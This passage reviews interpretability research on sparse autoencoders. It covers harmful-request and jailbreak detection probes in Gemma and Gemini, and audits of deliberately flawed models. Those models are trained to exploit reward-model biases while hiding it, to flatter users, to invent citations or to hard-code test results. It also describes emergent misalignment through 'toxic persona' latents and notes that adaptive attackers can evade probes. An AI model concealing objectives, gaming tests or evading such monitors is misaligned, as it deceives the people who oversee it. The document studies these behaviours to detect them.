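In February 2025, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested SAE probes on a much wider range of tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence mentions a living room, whether one statement implies another, and whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each task, they took the activation of the last token at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, selected the 16 or 128 SAE latents whose average values differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression to them.

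Kantamneni and colleagues compared the SAE probes with five methods that used raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. They measured how much someone would gain from having the SAE probes as well. They picked the best of the five methods on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. Then they added the SAE probes to the list, picked again on validation data, and checked whether the test AUC improved. They did this because if researchers try many SAE probes and report whichever does best on the test data, some will beat the other methods by luck.

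This procedure needs validation data that resemble the test data. The two differ when the labels are wrong or the test data come from a different source, so the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression in those conditions.

| Condition | What the team changed | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | up to 1,024 training examples | slight loss when added to the list |
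| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no average gain |
| Imbalanced data | 5% to 95% positive examples | no average gain |
| Noisy labels | up to half of the labels flipped | no average gain |
| Shifted data | translated or altered test examples, on eight tasks | often worse than logistic regression |

The selection procedure picked SAE probes for 14 of the 113 datasets under ordinary conditions and for up to 40 under some harder ones, but they didn't do better on the test data. The team chose layer 20 because ordinary probes did best there. This slightly favours ordinary probes, since an SAE might isolate some concepts better at another layer.

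The shifted data are the most direct test of the hypothesis, and Kantamneni and colleagues looked into why the SAE probes failed on them. For each of three tasks, they had a language model rank eight latents by relevance, based on the latents' descriptions, so they could drop those that looked like accidental cues. This raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.02 and 0.05 on two of the tasks, much less than the probes had lost, so accidental cues were only a small part of the problem.

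A larger factor was that the relevant latents responded to a narrower range of text than their labels suggested. One latent described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. The bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to its subject in many languages, so latents evidently differ a great deal in how well they generalise across languages.

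### Early wins that faded

Several results first looked like successes for SAEs. One came from max-pooling, which Bricken and colleagues had found important. When Kantamneni and colleagues pooled latents over the whole prompt, SAE probes began to win more often, but the baselines were still looking at only one token. Pooling raw activations in the same way is a poor baseline, because it takes the maximum of each coordinate separately, and the coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. The team therefore built an attention probe, which learns where in the prompt to look:

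$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot x_s}}.$$

The vector $v$ detects the concept in the activation $x_t$ of token $t$, and $q$ decides how much weight each token gets. This removed more than half of the wins:

| SAE probe uses | Baseline uses | SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| last token | last token | 2.2% |
| highest value in the prompt | last token | 19.6% |
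| whichever validates better | last token or attention, whichever validates better | 8.7% |

Sparse autoencoders also helped expose flaws in two datasets, but linear probes could reveal similar problems. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one latent fired on many sentences that contained errors but were labelled grammatical. A vote of three language models differed from the labels for 25% of a sample of 1,000. Logistic regression found many of the same mislabelled sentences. In a dataset of human and AI writing, a latent for full stops had an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in one. Running a probe trained on this dataset over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text showed that it also responded to punctuation.

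The SAE kept some advantage on the grammar data. Where the language models disagreed with the original labels, the single latent was right more often than a probe on 128 latents, which did better than logistic regression. Labelling mistakes can't affect how a latent is learned without labels, though the labels are still used to select latents. The SAE also made the problems easier to find because public tools already described its latents.

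Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight types of SAE released over about 15 months. Newer types were better at reconstruction, but the upward trend in probing performance was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Detecting harmful intent in Gemma

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the test most closely associated with their decision to deprioritise SAEs. They wanted an objectively measurable task that other people cared about and on which they expected SAEs to have an edge. They chose detecting harmful user requests, including those that used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to stop a model from refusing. The correct label depended on the request, regardless of whether the model complied.

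To make the test hard, the team held back two jailbreaks and used different sources of prompts. They also rewrote harmful-looking prompts to make the requests harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. A probe that detected only dangerous vocabulary would misclassify these prompts.

| | Training and validation | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful), Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), prompts that models often refuse by mistake, an internal chat dataset |
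| Jailbreaks | four, mostly weaker ones | two others |
| Harmless rewrites | count the words; ignore one instruction in a list | repeat in capitals; list synonyms |
| Examples | 4,046 and 1,014 | 3,850 |

The probes used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Taking the highest score on any token (max-pooling) worked best, though using only the marker at the end of the user's message worked about as well. The team thinks Gemma gathers information about the request at that marker, which may be why max-pooling helped less here than it had at Anthropic.

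A plain linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 out of distribution. The best single latent couldn't fit the training data. A probe on five latents closed most of the gap in distribution, and one on about 20 was nearly perfect there. But out of distribution, the 20-latent probe did noticeably worse than the linear probe, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Choosing latents by their average difference between classes or by an L1 penalty gave similar results.

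Smith and colleagues suspected that their SAEs were at a disadvantage because Google had trained the original ones for the chat model on web text formatted as user messages, without any of the model's own replies. They trained new SAEs on real conversations and also fine-tuned the existing ones. Both approaches helped about equally, and fine-tuning closed roughly half the gap to the linear probe. In some cases the best single latent then came close to the linear probe out of distribution. Further changes, such as resetting some latents or adding the probe's own prompts to the SAE's training data, made no clear difference.

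Another test removed the limit on the number of latents. The team fitted a linear probe to the SAE's reconstruction and compared it with a probe on the original activation:

| AUC lost by using the reconstruction | Training | Test, same distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.039 |

Out of distribution, the probe ranked about one pair of prompts in 1,000 in the wrong order when it used the original activation, and about one in 20 when it used the original SAE's reconstruction. The reconstruction evidently kept enough information to separate familiar prompts but lost some of what made the probe work on new ones. Fine-tuning the SAE on more suitable text reduced this loss by only about a fifth.

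### The question marks in the data

The SAEs did help the team prepare the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. The harmless source contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. The sources also differed in formatting, such as whether prompts ended in brackets. Smith and colleagues removed these differences before the final comparison.

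The linear probe's result therefore understates the value of the SAEs. A linear probe trained on the original data would presumably have learned to look for question marks too, and might have generalised less well. But the team thinks it could eventually have found the problem without SAEs, for instance by looking for the ordinary text that most activates a probe, as Kantamneni and colleagues did. Because the fault is in the data, the SAE also doesn't have to belong to the model that the team wants to monitor. One could look for the fault with an SAE on Gemma before training a probe on a larger model.

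### Whether a perfect SAE should have won

After seeing the results, the team became unsure whether even an ideal SAE ought to beat a linear probe. Both kinds of probe were almost perfect on new examples from the training distribution, so neither had simply memorised noise. The difference had to come from which patterns they relied on, and Smith and colleagues list four explanations for why a few latents might be the wrong ones:

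1. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, even in an SAE that matches the model's concepts exactly.
2. It may be a simple combination, but the SAE hasn't learned the concepts cleanly.
3. Some of the concepts may be missing from the dictionary, so the probe has to approximate them with other latents.
4. The SAE may represent accidental cues just as well as the real ones, so sparsity doesn't favour the right choice.

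The team suspects a mixture of causes. The gains from chat data and the losses in the reconstruction both suggest that some concepts are missing or poorly learned, which could be fixable. If accidental cues are the problem, researchers could remove the latents that represent them. But the team had already cleaned the data, and this kind of pruning brought only small gains in the 113-dataset study.

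If harmful intent depends on many concepts at once, a better SAE wouldn't help a sparse probe much. Suppose that each of $m$ independent clues is one standard deviation higher on average in harmful prompts, and a probe adds them up. If only a share $s$ of the clues still work on new prompts and the rest become noise, the probe's AUC is

$$\Phi\!\left(s\sqrt{m/2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 20 clues, the AUC is 0.999 on familiar prompts but 0.94 when half the clues stop working. With 200 clues, it stays above 0.999 in both cases. So a probe on 20 perfectly clean latents could look excellent in training and still generalise worse than a linear probe that combines hundreds of weak signals. These numbers are invented, but they show that the pattern in Gemma doesn't require a faulty SAE.

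Smith and colleagues say this possibility could be a fundamental problem, because people want to detect concepts such as harmful intent, or it could mean that the labels reflect fuzzy human judgements. But if the labels were that fuzzy, it would be surprising that a linear probe generalised so well.

### The argument for deprioritising SAEs

The experiment alone didn't persuade the team to change direction. Their argument was roughly as follows:

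1. SAEs would be most valuable if their latents were the true concepts that a model uses. Current SAEs are far from this, and such a set of true concepts may not exist.
2. An imperfect description could still be worth having. But if SAEs will eventually help with ambitious goals, such as detecting whether a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, they should make something new possible today.
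3. Detecting harmful intent is a useful task on which the team expected SAEs to do well, and they lost to a linear probe.
4. Other studies found poor results for probing, steering and unlearning, and most clear successes were on niche or contrived tasks.
5. If SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be this hard to find tasks on which they beat simpler methods.
6. The field's large investment made most sense if SAEs were going to transform interpretability. As this now looked unlikely, the team would put its effort elsewhere, at least for the time being.

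The conclusion depends heavily on the claim that good uses should be easy to find. Smith and colleagues concede that any single failure shows little, because nobody knew which tasks suited SAEs. Most of the tests also involved properties that researchers could already name and label, and supervised methods are strongest on such properties. The tests are therefore good evidence against using SAEs to detect known concepts, but much weaker evidence about whether SAEs can help find unknown ones.

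The evidence from other studies was not fully independent. Two members of the team, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also co-wrote the 113-dataset study, and a third, Arthur Conmy, co-wrote the unlearning study by Farrell and colleagues. The steering results in AxBench came from a separate group.

The team deprioritised SAEs without abandoning them. It said that they were not useless, that other people should continue to work on them, and that it might return to them if someone made progress on their main faults. It expected SAEs to remain useful for exploring puzzling behaviour and checking datasets. It wanted researchers to spend less time improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more time understanding why SAEs fail at practical tasks. It saw Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example of fixing a known fault. Its own next projects included comparing models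 before and after further training, and studying models trained to deceive. The same team released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later.

### Objections and replies

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who had worked on SHIFT, disputed what the probing experiment showed. He argued that even if an SAE split activations into understandable latents with nothing missing, a probe on a few of those latents might still generalise no better than an ordinary probe. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which is a claim about classification in general.

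Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, replied to Marks that he would have been content if the SAEs had come close. The size of the gap suggested to him that they had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't one or because the SAEs were bad. The example with many weak clues supports Marks, since it produces a sizeable gap even with perfect latents. But Nanda also argued that, whatever the cause of the gap, losing at an important task counts against SAEs if the case for them is that they are practical. He added that the accumulated failures and faults had changed his mind, and that the team disagreed about how much weight to give this one experiment.

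Marks also thought some of these failures should lower people's opinion of interpretability as a whole. He didn't count a linear probe as interpretability when someone used it only to classify and never examined its direction. If such a probe solved a task, he thought, the task didn't require understanding the model. Conmy largely agreed and said he had become less optimistic about interpretability in general, but he still thought SAEs had achieved too little for the effort put into them.

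Marks argued that a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones a classifier may rely on. In SHIFT, a person did this by removing gender-related latents from a classifier that predicted professions from biographies. Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too, so the task was easier than he had thought. He still maintained that SHIFT addresses a real problem, because it can remove a known cue without labelled data that isolate it. A respondent questioned how often this would matter, since people willing to put a lot of work into interpretability could usually put the same work into collecting better data.

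Tom McGrath of Goodfire defended unsupervised methods, arguing that only they can teach us something new. In the same exchange, which Marks reposted, Nanda replied that people had hoped SAEs would find unexpected concepts, represent them crisply, and describe everything in an activation. His team had tested the last two, and he still considered the first promising, which removes much of the disagreement. The tests give people who hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts a strong reason to change their minds, but little reason to those who always saw SAEs as a rough way to generate ideas.

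A reader of the post by Smith and colleagues suggested instead that the model may have its own notion of harm, slightly different from the one in the benchmarks. A latent that captured the model's notion would score worse on the benchmarks but might better predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it refuses. The experiment scored probes only against human labels, so it can't rule this out.

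### A commercial counterexample

Later in 2025, SAE probes did perform best on a practical task. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a system that finds personal information, such as names and addresses, in English and Japanese messages to Rakuten's AI agents. For privacy reasons, Goodfire trained the system only on synthetic messages, so it had to generalise to real ones. The system read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, which ran alongside the main model.

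On real messages, probes on SAE latents found more of the personal information than attention probes or probes on raw activations did, and Rakuten deployed the SAE probes. Goodfire sells interpretability services, so it had an interest in this result, but it also reported that the SAE probes didn't beat ordinary ones on English-only data from the training distribution. It also found that a smaller language model it had fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probes at finding the exact boundaries of each item, and did better when partial matches counted.

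The main comparison used a random forest on the latents and boosted trees on the activations. Both methods use decision trees, which split on one coordinate at a time. This suits latents much better than activations, whose coordinates are arbitrary. But Goodfire found that boosted trees worked better than logistic regression on the activations, and the attention probes, which don't have this limitation, also generalised less well than the SAE probes. The choice of classifier is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference.

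Goodfire suggests several other reasons why its results differ from those of earlier studies. The shift from synthetic to real messages may be larger than the shifts in those studies, and the probes judged individual tokens instead of whole prompts. The SAE had only eight latents per dimension, which may have reduced feature splitting. Llama was also trained on less Japanese than English. Goodfire varied the language, the share of wrong labels, the amount of training data and the size of the shift, and the SAE probes did better in nearly all of its experiments, with English-only data as the main exception. These tests don't settle the cause, which Goodfire leaves to future research.

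### From SAEs to probes in Gemini

In July 2025, Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes". He also warned against being too impressed by the near-perfect result on Gemma. Jailbreaks that get past a model's refusals often leave its recognition of harm intact, so a probe can catch them. But people had so far had little opportunity to design attacks against the probes themselves.

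In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team generalised from its experience in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which recommends that researchers choose a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, find a task on current models that measures progress towards it, and try the simplest methods first. The team says that it made significant mistakes in 2024 by judging SAEs on reconstruction and sparsity, and that it learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs could make activations understandable. It learned much more from tests on practical tasks. The team now considers SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but prefers to build a labelled dataset once it knows what it wants to study. In a footnote, it acknowledges the Rakuten result as an interesting exception.

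One objection in the comments was that major discoveries rarely begin with a clear idea of how they will be useful, so this approach could discourage the most important work. The team had partly conceded this in its programme. It thinks some researchers should follow their curiosity, but that too many already do.

In January 2026, Kramár, Engels and colleagues published *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which described probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They said their findings had informed probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini. Conmy and Nanda were co-authors. A probe adds little to the cost of running Gemini, which computes the activations anyway, whereas asking another language model to check every request could double that cost.

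The simplest probe, which averages its score over all tokens, failed badly under realistic conditions. Some test prompts contained around 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code. In a prompt that long, a harmful request that raises the scores of 100 tokens by 10 each raises the average by only about 0.001. Using the highest score in the prompt avoids this problem, but a long harmless prompt offers many chances for a false alarm. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest result.

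| Classifier | Attacks missed in long prompts | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 99% | 70% | 48% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 2% | 3% | 14% | 14% | 8.6% |
| Selected probe | 3% | 2% | 42% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6% | 9% | 21% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

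The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because almost all real requests are harmless. The selected probe came close to Gemini 2.5 Flash on this measure at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When the probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to Flash, the error was lower than for either alone, though the estimate had a wide margin of uncertainty. None of these methods stopped determined attackers who adapted their prompts.

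A linear probe on Gemma detected two new jailbreaks almost perfectly in 2025, but a similar probe missed 70% of known jailbreaks in 2026. The tasks differ, since the 2026 probe had to distinguish requests for cyberattacks from similar-looking legitimate security work while keeping false alarms very low. Still, the "out of distribution" tests in the 2025 experiment evidently involved much milder changes than a deployed system faces. Kramár and colleagues improved the 2026 probes by changing how they combined tokens and by training them on more varied prompts. None of the 16 classifiers in their main comparison used an SAE, so it remains unknown whether SAE latents would have helped with these harder shifts.

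## Discovering concepts nobody had labelled

Unlike linear probes, prompts and difference-of-means directions, an SAE doesn't need someone to name the property of interest in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this difference explains much of SAEs' mixed record. They think SAEs may be worse than simpler methods at acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones.

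### Known and unknown concepts

The distinction between known and unknown concepts depends on whether the concept is the input to a task or its output. Detecting a concept, steering towards it and unlearning it all start from something a researcher has named, whereas asking which properties of a headline attract clicks yields concepts as the answer. An unknown concept can be as familiar as surprise, as long as the researcher couldn't have said beforehand that it was the answer.

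Peng and colleagues also argue that unreliable latents do less harm in discovery. The latent only has to suggest a concept. Researchers can then label the texts for that concept directly and test the idea without the latent. Suppose a concept appears in a share $p$ of headlines and raises average clicks by $d$, and a latent fires on a share $r$ of those headlines and on no others. If the misses have nothing to do with clicks, headlines that activate the latent will outperform the rest by

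$$d\,\frac{1-p}{1-pr}.$$

If a concept appears in 2% of headlines and the latent misses half of those, this is $0.99d$. The misses make the effect harder to distinguish from chance but hardly change its estimated size. A detector built on the same latent would miss half of the headlines that contain the concept. However, checking a suggestion can only show that it is wrong, not reveal a concept for which the SAE has no latent.

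Peng and colleagues drew this distinction after the main results were known, so its fit with those results is weak evidence for it. The failures on the 113 probing datasets, in AxBench and in biology unlearning all involve known concepts, but so do some successes, such as finding personal information for Rakuten and blocking regular expressions. Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs may be useful for known concepts too, so the distinction is only a tendency.

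There is also less evidence about discovery. One example is the question-mark latent at Google DeepMind, though the team thought it could have found the problem by other means. Peng and colleagues give most weight to two others. In one, Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". They found a latent for "rabbit" active before the model began the second line, which suggested that it plans its rhymes, and they confirmed this by intervening on the model. Lindsey's team used a method closely related to SAEs, and Peng and colleagues report no comparison with another method. The other example did include a comparison with competing methods.

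### Generating hypotheses from text

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, used SAEs to study collections of text instead of the inside of a language model. All five authors also wrote the position paper. Their method has three steps:

1. Convert each text into an embedding of 1,536 numbers with an OpenAI model, and train a small TopK SAE, with about a thousand latents, on the embeddings.
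2. Fit a regression with an L1 penalty that predicts the outcome, such as clicks, from a few of the latents.
3. Have GPT-4o label those latents. Each label becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention being surprised or shocked get more clicks".

They prove that if a latent predicts the outcome and its label is accurate, the label also predicts the outcome. Let $S$ be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without a property. Then

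$$S(\text{label}) \ge S(\text{latent}) - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is roughly one minus the label's precision or recall, whichever is lower. This guarantee is too weak to rely on for headlines, where most of the effects were between 0.1 and 0.2. To guarantee that an effect of 0.13 survives at all, the label would need precision and recall above 87%. Testing on new data therefore matters more than the proof.

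For that test, each method proposed 20 hypotheses about each of three datasets. GPT-4o-mini labelled unseen texts for each hypothesis, and a regression on all 20 at once showed how many had a statistically significant effect. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* compares the SAE method with three others. BERTopic sorts texts into topics, NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model label its neurons, and HypoGenic shows a language model some examples and asks it for hypotheses.

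| Method | Significant: headlines | Significant: restaurant reviews | Significant: speeches in Congress | Cost for the speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 15 | 15 | 15 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | $0.19 |
| HypoGenic | 3 | 12 | 5 | $11.02 |

Of the SAE's 60 hypotheses, 45 were significant, compared with at most 24 for any other method. Peng and colleagues add that the SAE also did better than selecting embedding coordinates directly, so it contributed to the result. All 15 of its headline hypotheses stayed significant after the team controlled for five hypotheses from an earlier study of the same data.

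The lead is smaller on other measures. Together, all 20 SAE hypotheses predicted which of two versions of a headline was more popular, with an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.66 for NLParam. The team also ran a test with known answers, in which a text counted as positive if it belonged to any of five hidden topics. On congressional bills, the SAE's hypotheses matched the true topics with an F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.65 for BERTopic's. The gap was wider on Wikipedia articles, where the SAE scored 0.58 and BERTopic 0.48.

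This is good evidence that SAEs can help with discovery, but they may not keep outperforming direct prompting of language models. Movva and colleagues expected direct prompting to do poorly because a model could read only a few examples at a time and had limited ability to reason about them. They used models available in early 2025, and newer ones are much less limited in both respects. The SAE's efficiency is probably a more durable advantage, since it can process a whole dataset without a language model reading every text. Researchers have begun to apply the approach to social science questions, and *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) proposes pairing it with statistical tests designed for many hypotheses.

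### Finding a flaw that researchers had planted

Discovery is harder to score inside a language model because nobody has a list of what there is to find. Researchers solve this problem with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. In the best-known example, from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and others trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit errors in reward models, the models that score replies during training.

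The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. An auditor succeeds by finding the motive that links these habits.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the hidden objective. That count alone is little evidence about SAEs, because *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that success in this early work depended heavily on access to the model's training data. Human teams also can't repeat the game, since they know the answer after the first attempt.

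In July 2025, Trenton Bricken and others replaced the teams with an AI agent, which researchers can restart from scratch as often as they like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent won 13% of the time when working alone and 42% when researchers ran many copies and pooled their findings. A single agent tended to fixate on its early guesses. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were both key to winning.

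Agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the flawed model, but they failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the invented study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that an SAE may be mainly a complicated way to search for incriminating text here. A developer auditing its own model would usually have the training data, but the relevant documents might be extremely rare, or the flaw might not come from any particular documents.

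*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a clear success under similarly favourable conditions. The researchers gave a Mistral and a Qwen model three hidden objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. They then collected transcripts in which the models pursued those objectives, and trained SAEs on the part of the activations that a shared dictionary couldn't explain. Suppressing what the SAEs had isolated reduced the planted behaviour from 100% to zero and left matched control answers unaffected. But the researchers chose prompts they knew would bring out each objective, so the experiment doesn't show that an SAE can find a flaw before someone has examples of it, only that it can isolate the flaw afterwards.

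### Fifty-six flawed models

AuditBench tests discovery on many more flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. They varied how they taught each behaviour and how they trained the model not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, then submitted up to ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

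To use the SAE, the researchers ran each model on 50 general questions about itself, had a language model remove tokens whose latents had no common theme, and gave the agent the 50 most active latents on each remaining token. With conversation alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four types of model. The best tool, which didn't use activations, had another language model write many varied passages for the target to continue as plain text, outside any conversation. It raised the success rate to 58%.

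SAEs did help the agent find one behaviour, a bias against regulating AI. In one type of model, the agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs without the SAE and 8 of 16 with it, because latents for AI governance and criticism of government gave it topics to ask about. With each of three other tools, the agent found the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

Some of the failures may come from the agent rather than the SAE. In a model that cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, the SAE turned up a latent for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the lists contain many latents, and the agent has to choose among them without knowing what it is looking for. The SAE was also at a disadvantage because Goodfire had released it for the original Llama before these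 flawed versions existed. Still, these were unknown concepts in the sense that Peng and colleagues mean, and simple methods found them better than the SAE did.

### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic compared SAEs with a new method on the reward-model game. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) also compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a few short paragraphs of text instead of a list of latents. It consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. One copy, $V$, turns an activation $x$ into a text $t$, and the other, $R$, turns the text back into an activation. Training reduces the average of

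$$\lVert x - R(t) \rVert^2, \qquad t \sim V(x).$$

This loss does not require the text to be readable or true. To keep it readable, the team first trains both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalises large departures from that starting point. After full training, the reconstructions explained 60–80% of the variance.

For the game, the team trained an NLA and an SAE on the same layer of the flawed model, using general data that excluded the documents about the invented study. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it had no knowledge of the original experiment. It could prompt the flawed model and had different combinations of the SAE, the NLA and a search tool for the training data. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the final reports. To win, a report had to establish that the model had learned about its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon; listing strange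 habits wasn't enough.

SAEs did not reliably raise the auditor's success rate in any combination of tools. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. The NLA also helped when the auditor could search all the training data. It made no difference when the search covered only the first stage of training, because the auditor typically searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost at once.

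The auditor's reports cite SAE latents for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that an SAE learns concepts that appear often and directly in its training data, and may miss those that are rare or that a model infers by connecting many documents. Discussions of reward models' errors are much rarer in ordinary text than recipes with chocolate. This fits the results on Claude 3 Sonnet, where the SAEs mostly lacked latents for rare concepts.

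It also suggests that the argument of Peng and colleagues needs another condition. The concept must be common in the text on which the SAE was trained, as well as unknown to the researcher. The headline study met this condition automatically, because Movva and colleagues trained the SAE on the headlines they wanted to explain. The successful audits met it only because the training data included the incriminating documents or examples of the behaviour.

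### How fair the comparison was

The inventors of NLAs ran this comparison, and they had more reason to tune their own method than the SAE. They also changed an earlier grading rule that, in their view, gave too little credit for evidence from inside the model. The new rule could help either method, but in practice it mostly helps the one that finds such evidence. But the group also had experience with SAEs. Joshua Batson, for example, had co-written *Towards Monosemanticity*. AuditBench, which didn't include NLAs, also found little benefit from SAEs.

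A larger problem is that the two methods started with different information. Both copies of the model in the NLA began with the flawed model's weights, which already contained what it had learned about the invented study. The SAE had to learn everything from activations on general text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they would start an NLA the same way in a real audit, so the comparison is a fair way to choose between the tools. It is weaker evidence that text describes activations better than sparse latents do, because the NLA might be repeating information already in its weights.

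One result counts against that explanation. Although NLAs trained on a later layer also started from the flawed model's weights, their outputs mentioned individual biases but never reward models, so the content of the activations must matter. The result also shows how much depended on the choice of layer. The team chose the right one because earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias there, and an auditor facing an unfamiliar flaw would not have that information.

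NLAs often produce false statements about the text the model has just read, and false statements about the model's reasoning are harder to catch. SAEs mostly avoid these problems because their one-step encoder is much less able to introduce false information. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the false statements in NLAs for Qwen3-8B by rewarding accuracy near the end of training. They also found that longer training could make NLAs worse at some auditing tasks even while reconstruction kept improving.

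NLAs also require more compute than SAEs. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so applying one to every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. An SAE needs only one small calculation per token, so it is better suited to searching large amounts of text for something an auditor can then examine by other means.

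## Use in safety assessments of frontier models

OpenAI and Anthropic have used SAEs to investigate their own production models. They usually start from behaviour that looks wrong and use the latents to work out what the model was representing at the time.

### Persona latents in GPT-4o

Jan Betley and others discovered that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied its cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They produced the same effect by training GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They measured it by having a grading model judge answers to 44 prompts, including a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world.

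Their SAE had 2.1 million latents, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o before its chat training. They searched for the latents behind the change as follows:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on the 44 prompts, and compute how much each latent's average activation rises.
2. Keep the 1,000 latents with the largest average rise across nine misaligned models.
3. Steer the original model with each of these at a fixed strength, and keep the 40 that cause the most misalignment.
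4. Adjust the strength for each latent so that no more than 10% of answers are incoherent, and keep the ten with the strongest effect.
5. Steer the misaligned models in the opposite direction, and check whether they improve.

The strongest of the ten latents, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" latent, fires on quotes from morally dubious characters in web text. In chats, it fires on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without rules, and it distinguishes these from other jailbreaks with an AUC of 0.93. Amplifying it made GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine latents relate to sarcasm.

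The team chose the ten latents for their ability to cause misalignment, so it isn't surprising that they all do. The better evidence is that the same latents also reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models, and that they fire on text that fits their effects.

Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learns many personas from its original training text. Bad advice is more likely to come from a malicious or sarcastic character, so training on it strengthens those personas, which then affect the model's other answers. As evidence, steering the original model with the toxic persona latent made it better at predicting the bad advice in every dataset and worse at predicting almost all the good advice.

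*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four open-weight models. Steering with single latents produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in normal models and returned misaligned models to nearly normal rates.

### A possible early warning

The increase in the toxic persona latent's activation perfectly separated the misaligned fine-tunes from the others. This result is partly circular, because the team had found the latent by looking for increased activation in nine of the misaligned models. But the latent was also active in models trained on subtly wrong advice, which weren't among the nine.

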